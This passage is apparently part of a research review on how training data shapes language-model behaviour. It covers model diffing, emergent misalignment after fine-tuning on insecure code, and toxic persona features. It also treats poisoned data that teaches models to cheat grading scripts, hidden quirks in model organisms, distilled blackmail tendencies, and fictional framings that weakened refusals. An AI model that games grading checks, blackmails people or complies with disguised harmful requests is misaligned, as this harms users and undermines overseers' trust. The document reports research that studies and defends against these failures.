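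The main measure was the trace of the Fisher matrix, a curvature that reflects how quickly predictions change as a component's parameters change. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same component, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its parameters and the training step.

Most of the agreement between curvature and ablation effect came from a trend shared across components. Each component's curvature had a correlation of 0.50 with the median ablation effect across the whole model, and 0.26 with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. Curvature therefore tracks when components in general become more or less important, but it doesn't reliably show which component is changing. Still, 82% of components showed some agreement beyond the shared trend.

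A second measure was closer to the learning coefficient. It counts constrained directions instead of adding up their curvature:

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and s sets how much curvature a direction needs before it counts. A direction with sμ = 100 contributes 0.495 to the count. Doubling its curvature doubles its contribution to the trace but raises its contribution to the count only to 0.498. Changes in this count were more specific to each component, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. But within the bracket circuit, the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, so the count, which estimates their complexity,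 barely changed.

At the final checkpoint, estimates of the learning coefficient ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for that text.

They also found that, at standard settings, SGLD moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When they pulled the parameters back towards that solution strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull and not the data. Ji's team avoided the problem by accepting only settings that preserved the predictions. Baker's team had already named sampling quality as the method's main limitation. If the sampler behind the Pythia-14M clusters also strayed, the clusters could still be meaningful, because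 damaged copies of a model can reveal which tokens depend on the same heads. But the clusters would then describe those damaged copies more than the geometry around the trained model.

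## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a person to read, which makes it easier to connect a change inside the model to the training text than when comparing two pretraining checkpoints. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing two related models. Anthropic likens it to the diff tools that show programmers which lines of a program changed. But fine-tuning can change a huge number of parameters slightly, so a list of changed parameters would explain little, and researchers usually compare the models' internal activity instead.

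### From a difference to a cause

A typical comparison runs both models on the same text and uses one sparse autoencoder to split their activity into features. For each feature, the researchers subtract its average strength before fine-tuning from its average strength afterwards:

$$\Delta_i = \bar\alpha_i^{\text{after}} - \bar\alpha_i^{\text{before}}$$

They rank the features by this difference and test the top ones by steering, which means adding a multiple s of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answers:

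$$h' = h + s\,\varphi_i$$

If the feature drives the new behaviour, a positive s should produce that behaviour in the original model, and a negative s should suppress it in the fine-tuned one.

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 0% of test questions before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards.

| Feature | Change in average strength | Harmful answers, original model with the feature raised | Harmful answers, fine-tuned model with the feature suppressed |
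|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | +0.80 | 0% | 30% |
| Speech by fictional villains | +0.30 | 40% | 2% |

The list feature changed more, perhaps because the fine-tuning answers contained many lists, but only the villain feature affects the harmful answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that fine-tuning had made harmful. Most of the features that changed the most were about things like the structure of a conversation, and a feature's rank by amount of change did not predict how well it steered the model. To cancel out changes due only to subject matter, they compared each harmful model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, rather than with the original model.

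An autoencoder trained only on the original model can also miss features that fine-tuning created, because it represents every change using features the original model already had. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to avoid this by training the autoencoder further on the fine-tuned model or its data and tracking how the features changed. Another option is to train a crosscoder on both models.

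### New mechanisms or old ones

Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning leaves many of a model's internal mechanisms unchanged. In Zucchet's experiments with invented biographies, the attention patterns used to recall facts hardly changed during fine-tuning, even as the model lost many of the facts. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training for safety and training for helpfulness relied on many of the same neurons but needed different activity in them. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activity typical of helpfulness training, the model became less safe. Giving them the activity typical of safety training made it less helpful.

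Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models one neuron at a time, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning, so this comparison needs no autoencoder. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activity and wᵢ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. This vector is the same for every input, so researchers can describe a neuron by what activates it and what it adds, and check whether fine-tuning changed either.

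Shone and Dunlap applied this to models that had acquired hidden or harmful behaviours through other fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. Looking at the neurons also helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. In a second case study, they examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

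Fine-tuning could connect a model's existing neurons into a new circuit. Whether that circuit counts as a new mechanism depends on whether a mechanism is defined by its neurons or by the connections between them.

### Bad code and bad behaviour

Reuse could explain why a narrow dataset sometimes has broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

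In their main control, Betley's team used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on that version mostly did not produce the broad misbehaviour, so the code alone was not responsible. The intentions implied by the conversation seemed to matter. The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

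*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) confirmed the basic effect in four model families, using secure code as the control. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 out of 100 for alignment after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, which scored 82.1 and 61.0 respectively.

The teaching-material control has been harder to reproduce in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find the expected difference in a calculation of the first training update, where the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the educational one did. This supports an effect of the framing when the code is the same. But ordinary chat data pushed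 harder still, so the calculation is not a general measure of how harmful a dataset is.

### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers found a feature that can switch this behaviour on and off. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that training data other than code could cause the same behaviour. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not after training on good advice about the same subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

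Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning. By steering with these features, they narrowed the set to ten that strongly affected misalignment.

Wang and colleagues called the most powerful feature the toxic persona feature. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character without rules. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%, so incoherence alone does not explain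 the effect. The change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the fine-tuning loss. The fine-tuned model then also expresses the character's opinions on other subjects, such as dictators and bank robbery.

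Experiments with reinforcement learning fit this explanation. The model received only a score for each answer, with no bad examples to copy, and it still became broadly misaligned when the score rewarded bad advice. After such training, the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini writes out before answering sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

No single feature accounts for all of the misbehavior, though. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Obviously bad advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on different datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behavior matched the effect of any single feature.

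Vetter and colleagues found similar features in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature for a harmful jailbreak persona produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with randomly chosen features that had also changed a lot during fine-tuning. These produced coherent misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. Most of the chosen features still had little effect, so a plausible label helped identify features that cause misalignment but was far from sufficient.

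### A subspace that was there beforehand

The OpenAI study found its features after the models had become misaligned. Nadaf looked for the structure responsible for misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each response through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description.

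For each of four fields (code, medicine, finance and sport), Nadaf extracted the four directions that captured most of this difference. Each set of four spans a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The average overlap between fields was 0.513, where 1 means identical subspaces. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120). The model evidently represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways.

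Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the shared subspace from its activity at every step. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

With a single direction (1, 0), for example, activity of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The table compares this with three other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
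|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activity during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Remove the subspace from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with unchanged gradients |
| Add the subspace's direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | none when adding a random direction |
| Remove the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model answers | about a third fewer | almost no change when removing a random subspace |

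When the direction was added to the original model, misalignment rose with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Nadaf fixed the subspace before the harmful fine-tuning, so it can't be a by-product of that training.

Removing the subspace from the weight gradients stops the chosen matrices from being updated along it, but training can still change the activity along it, for instance when an update alters the input to a later layer. Nadaf interprets the results to mean that the model uses the subspace when it answers, but the updates responsible for the new behaviour mostly point in other directions. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient experiments trained only two kinds of matrix, while the activity experiments trained seven.

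When the rate fell to 0%, the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and its score on that task dropped from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any reckless character, which would prevent both the narrow and the broad behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show how to let a model learn a narrow task safely.

Nadaf tested one model, which had already been trained to act as an assistant. That training might have created or sharpened the subspace, so the result shows that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that it came from pretraining. Interventions during training can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing the direction. Misalignment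 rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimizer compensated for the steering.

### Whether the personas themselves deteriorate

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to portray distinct, consistent characters, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They offer this as an addition to the persona explanation, since a model could shift towards a villainous persona and lose some of this ability at the same time.

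Asking the model to play a different character, such as a nurse or a farmer, can help distinguish the two accounts. If fine-tuning has only made a villain the default, the model should play these other characters about as well as before. If its general ability to represent characters has deteriorated, they should become cruder and less consistent too.

Costa and Vicente had models play 100 characters and, as each one, answer every item of a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the extremes, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

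Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Across the four model families, the measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the instability. The two kinds of training differed more in how far the answers varied. Answers that varied after secure training mostly moved by one point, while about half to three-quarters of those that varied after insecure training spanned two points or more.

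A general loss of ability does not explain this. None of the four families became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test. GPT-4o also made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple lookup task that used the same answer format as the questionnaire.

The word "collapse" fits some of the results better than others. After insecure training, the average answers of different characters moved about 70% further apart because more of the answers were extreme. The characters remained distinct, but the models seem to have kept only the large differences between them.

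Measurements inside Qwen3-235B agree with that description. Costa and Vicente recorded its activity for 1,000 character prompts and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activity varies along:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four directions with equal variation give a ratio of 4. If the variation along one of them grows to nine times that of each of the others, the ratio falls to 1.7, even though the total variation has grown. The ratio was lower in the model trained on insecure code than in either the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers.

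This evidence is correlational, while the evidence for persona features includes interventions that switch the behaviour on and off. Nadaf produced misaligned answers without training the model at all, so lasting damage to its characters is not necessary for misalignment. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 120 examples of secure code. That is easier to explain if the model had changed its default character than if it had lost the ability to represent characters. But they measured harmful answers and did not check whether the characters became nuanced and consistent again.

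### Tracing persona features to text

If the harmful characters come from pretraining, the models must have learned them from some of the pretraining documents. Vetter and colleagues couldn't search those documents because the developers of the four models they studied had not published the pretraining data, so they searched a million web documents from an open corpus instead. They ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated the features that had produced misalignment in steering tests. Stories about villains, domination and the deliberate use of power to harm people ranked near the top.

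They then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, but this did not reliably make the models misaligned. They also used a language model to rewrite the same content as questions and answers. Training on this version clearly changed behaviour, even in models other than the one whose features they had used to select the documents. The subject matter alone therefore does not explain the change, and the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text must have contributed. The experiment does not fully separate these two effects.

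A document can also strongly activate a feature that it did little to form. Vetter and colleagues trained a model on the top documents but did not test leaving them out of pretraining, so their result gives no direct evidence that removing such stories would prevent emergent misalignment.

We have better evidence about what removing fine-tuning data would achieve. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Replacing enough bad examples with good ones therefore prevented misalignment on their test. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

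Adding good examples to harmful fine-tuning data can make a model more misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Each example came with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as the original model. In another version, only 20% of the data were cheating examples, and the rest were honest examples with an ordinary instruction. The rate then rose to 16% when the test included the grading-script instruction, but did not change when it included the ordinary one.

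Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the cheating data, the task and the special instruction always occur together, so there is no basis for linking the cheating to the instruction in particular. The honest examples contain the task without that instruction, so only the instruction predicts cheating. A filter applied to each example separately would miss this, because the effect of the cheating examples depends on what else is in the dataset.

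### Behaviours that are easier or harder to read

Most evidence that model diffing can reveal hidden behaviour comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave unusually. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can leave very plain traces in a model's activations. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first few tokens of random text. When they steered a model with that average, it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data.

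Such traces may be an artefact of how researchers train these models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Some models learned from example conversations, others from documents that implied the quirk, and others from pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training). For some methods, they mixed the quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated text.

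In the most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues reran OLMo's original preference-training stage with a small part of its data changed to favour the quirk, instead of adding a separate round of fine-tuning. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a quirk that appears more often would be easier to find. They excluded one group of submarine models because the quirk was too easy to guess from their ordinary answers.

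They then tried four methods of identifying the quirks from internal activity. One used activity differences to steer the model, and another used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The other two translated the differences directly into words. Success varied widely with the training method, even among models that showed the same quirk equally often. Few patterns held across all quirks, model families and detection methods, but the quirks taught during OLMo's own preference training were often among the hardest to identify.

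Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model were usually much harder still to identify. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 such models, each a student from one model family imitating a teacher from the other. Activation oracles were generally far less successful on these students than on their teachers.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. This does not contradict the findings in GPT-4o, because Szablewski and colleagues studied subtle quirks in models with about a billion parameters, while the misbehaviour in GPT-4o was conspicuous and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, which made the harmful features likely to stand out. A behaviour that develops gradually during a long, varied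 training stage could be much harder to find by comparing the model before and after.

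## Predicting the effects of a dataset before training on it

Predicting a dataset's effects before training is more useful than explaining them afterwards, because the developer can still edit the dataset. A prediction can also turn out wrong, whereas a researcher who already knows how a model changed can keep searching its features until one seems to explain the change. But the prediction has to account for how the model will generalise from the text as well as what the text contains. Few people who read the insecure code in Betley's experiment, for example, would have predicted emergent misalignment.

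Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). This is one reason its interpretability team has shifted from mainly trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before training, how a preference dataset will change a model. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells Silico, a product built on the method. Goodfire invites readers to sign up for Silico in its own account of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*.

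### How an unintended reward enters

The common method of preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. The labels act as a reward, r. If training found the best possible solution, the new model would give answer y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

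where π₀ is the old model and β is the strength of the penalty. Training thus tilts the old model's output towards answers with a higher reward.

The reward is a single number, but an answer can earn it in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues write it as a sum over concepts:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$$

Here cᵢ is a score for how clearly the answer shows concept i, such as accuracy or politeness. Any concept that tends to accompany the chosen answers gets a term in this sum, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

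As an invented example, suppose a model can give two equally accurate answers and gives the flattering one 10% of the time. If flattery adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. This unintentionally raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 45%.

### Reading the dataset through the model

Bhalla and colleagues find such terms by running the dataset through the model before DPO and using a sparse autoencoder to see which features are active in the two answers of each pair. A large autoencoder can split one concept, such as refusing, into many narrow features, so they group features that tend to be active together.

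They also group the pairs by which concepts appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Within each group, they can then ask whether the labels favour a concept. For pair i and feature g, they calculate

$$b_{i,g} = \mathbf{1}[\text{active in the chosen answer}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{active in the rejected answer}]$$

This is 1 if the feature is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging b over the features in cluster m gives u for that pair. The score for a group of pairs k is

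$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ inside group } k \;-\; \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ outside it}$$

In a made-up example, four features represent refusal. In one pair, three are active only in the rejected answer and one in both, so u is −0.75. If u averages −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.35, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse less often when the subject is crime fiction. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many kinds of features more active in them. Bhalla and colleagues run a statistical test on each difference and keep only those with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

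Another search starts from the prompts. It groups prompts with similar features and looks for differences between the chosen and rejected answers in each group. Refusals might be more common among chosen answers overall because they follow dangerous requests or because they follow harmless requests for advice, and a developer would want to encourage only refusals of dangerous requests.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

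Bhalla and colleagues tried both searches on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI used for its OLMo models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on Dolci with DPO.

For each cluster of features, the forecast was how much more active the cluster was in chosen answers than in rejected ones. To test the forecasts, the researchers had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and measured how much each cluster's activity in the answers changed. A straight line relating the forecast to the measured change accounts for 90% of the variation across clusters (R² = 0.9).

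The figure shows that common differences between the chosen and rejected answers carry over to the model in proportion, not that the method predicted 90% of the model's new behaviours. Each point is a cluster of features, measured by the same autoencoder in the dataset and in the models' answers, and the test prompts came from the training dataset. DPO is also designed to make a model's answers more like the chosen ones, so if those contain more bold text, a simple count of asterisks would also predict more bold text after training. The figure doesn't show whether features predict such changes better than plain word counts do.

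The forecasts that started from the prompts had an R² of 0.58. These forecasts are more specific, such as a forecast that the model will become more flattering in answers about physics. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker match because a group of prompts is often only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

Goodfire introduces the method as a way to predict the effects of reinforcement learning, but these tests used DPO, which trains on answers that already exist. In most reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, so nobody can read the full dataset in advance. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this case with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

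### Weaker refusals, invented links and flattery

Both searches found pairs in Dolci that its developers probably didn't intend. In one group, the chosen answers complied with unsafe requests and the rejected answers refused them. Many of the prompts used a fictional setting, such as a novel or an imaginary world without rules, to justify a request for harmful help.

Standard tests of harmful requests confirmed the forecast that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. This is better evidence than the R² because the test prompts came from outside Dolci and refusal is a behaviour that people care about. Refusals weakened in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, two Llama and two OLMo, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, so part of the change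 was an improvement.

The search by prompt found narrower problems. After DPO, the model gave many more web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and a check showed that nearly all were invented. It also praised pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, which it had answered neutrally before DPO. It became better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, and more likely to write crude fan fiction in which fish die from a character's flatulence.

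The physics result shows that a forecast can suggest tests researchers would otherwise have no reason to write. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more flattering in general, but scores on standard flattery tests barely changed. The cluster of physics prompts gave the researchers a reason to write a test for that subject.

### Four ways to stop a model learning a trait

Once developers know about an unwanted concept, they can try to prevent the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four remedies:

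- **Filtering** removes the examples, or only the tokens, in which the concept explains the preference.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.
- **Steering** pushes the model's internal activity towards the concept during training, so that the parameters don't have to change to produce it.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction asking for the concept during training and leaves it out afterwards. The model can attribute the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit.

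For reward shaping, the new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where s is the concept's score and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the flattery example, let s be 0.2 for the flattering answer and 0 for the other. With λ = 1, the two rewards are equal and flattery stays at 10%. With λ = 2, it falls to 1.5%, below where it started. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen the opposite behaviour, while filtering can only remove the pressure that comes from the data.

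To test the remedies on known traits, Bhalla and colleagues planted five in the training data, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For supervised fine-tuning, they took 5% of the prompts and rewrote their answers to show the trait. For DPO, they made new pairs for 5% of the prompts, in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. After training on the goblin data, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

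All four remedies considerably reduced the planted traits, though not equally. Removing individual tokens worked less well for a diffuse trait such as cheerfulness than for goblins, which depend on particular words. The goblin experiment tests the remedies more directly than the search for problems, because the researchers built their detector from separate examples of the trait they had planted. Goodfire, however, presents it as proof that the method can both find and fix a problem.

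Bhalla and colleagues got the most consistent results on Dolci's weak refusals from reward shaping, which raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the benchmark improvement from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering the rejected answers worked better than steering the chosen answers, which worked poorly. After the chosen answers were steered, the model's refusal direction had less effect on its behaviour, perhaps because the model had learned to counteract the steering.

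The narrower problems were harder to fix. The best remedy for each problem reduced it on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Some of the flattery on physics questions also remained. When the researchers removed the fan fiction examples from the DPO data, training still made the behaviour somewhat stronger. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Other DPO examples that reward writing fan fiction may have strengthened what the model had already learned from that group.

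These failures may arise because the formula treats each concept as a separate term. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with five kinds of formatting that they could count exactly: bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines and tables. Correcting for one usually reduced the others too, so many of the detectors seemed to respond to heavy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the total amount of formatting less. Flattery about physics combines a subject and a manner, so it may be impossible to subtract from the reward as a single concept.

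### Searching for a trait chosen in advance

Researchers who already know which trait worries them can screen the data more simply. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They find a direction v for a trait by taking the model's average activity when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. They then compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

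$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{training answer}} - h_{\text{own answer}})\cdot v$$

If a training answer measures 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8, the score is the difference, 0.2. The score is low because the model already flatters almost as much as the training answer does, so it has little more flattery to learn from it. A screen that measured only the training answer would miss how little the model has left to learn.

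*Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) adapts influence functions by replacing the gradient of one test answer with the gradient of a concept's activity, as measured by a probe or an autoencoder feature. The method estimates how much a training example would strengthen the concept in general, and the estimate depends less on the wording of a single answer.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compare this kind of method with a language model that reads the data. They noticed that DPO had made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests, but only when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

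The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's activity on the refusal from its activity on the compliant answer, then averaged these differences into a direction d. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the chosen one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and d. They took all the measurements on the model from before DPO, but they needed the later model to discover the behaviour, so they were explaining it after the fact. A developer could reuse d to screen the next dataset.

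Two other rankings served as comparisons. For one, GPT-5-mini judged how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other used gradients to approximate influence. The researchers then changed the data, repeated the DPO training, and tested the new models on 120 separate prompts.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest | 63% |
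| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe worked better than removing the same number chosen by the language model or the gradient method, but both of those did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the labels caused a small drop in a mathematics score.

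Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, they generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 answers to each request with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, from both the model before DPO and the model after it. Grading those 3.2 million answers with GPT-5-mini probably cost more than using it to rank the dataset. The probe would therefore probably save money only if it were reused or if the prompts could be found more cheaply.

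### When a language model can read the data instead

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) predicts the effects of training by having a language model read the data, without looking inside the model to be trained. Goodfire argues that this amounts to guessing what the model will learn, whereas features show what the model itself computes from the text. The argument is reasonable, but the company's account doesn't compare the two methods directly. Forecasts from features are also uncertain, with an R² of only 0.58 by prompt.

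The OLMo 2 experiment is a fairer comparison, though it gave the probe an advantage. Xiao and Aranguri built the probe from the exact behaviour they wanted to remove, while the language model judged only toxicity. Adding a measure of how well the answers followed instructions did not improve the language model's ranking. A reader given examples of the behaviour and asked to find pairs that would encourage it might have done better.

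Reading the documents may be enough to predict traits that are obvious in the text. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) accept in *GhostBusters* that language model judges can work well for such traits. The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when a trait is spread thinly across a dataset or doesn't appear in the text at all.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers, and the student may pick up the teacher's habits along with its abilities. In earlier experiments, students picked up negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail in a test scenario. Filtering out the documents that obviously showed the trait did not reliably prevent the transfer.

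The problem affects commercial models. Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy, often works surprisingly poorly.

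One study examined three traits of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For date confusion and blackmail, having a different teacher model answer certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. The original teacher's remaining answers were apparently enough to pass on the trait, while the new answers taught the student something different. A method that scores each document by the effect of removing it could therefore give these prompts a low score, even though changing their answers removes the trait.

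Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data. They tried many standard attribution methods, some using only the text and others using the model's internals. Removing the flagged examples had little effect on most of the behaviours they tested, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users "your feelings are valid". Methods that used the internals could fail even when the behaviour was easy to see in the text. Filtering may have worked better in the OLMo 2 preference data because each flagged pair directly contrasted a compliant response with a refusal.

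In the extreme case, called subliminal learning, the teacher's answers have no apparent connection to the trait, so reading them would not reveal it. For example, a student can acquire a preference for owls by training on text unrelated to owls, written by a teacher that had been told to like them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces this to a single direction in two open models. The instruction to the teacher acts much like adding a fixed vector to its activity, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

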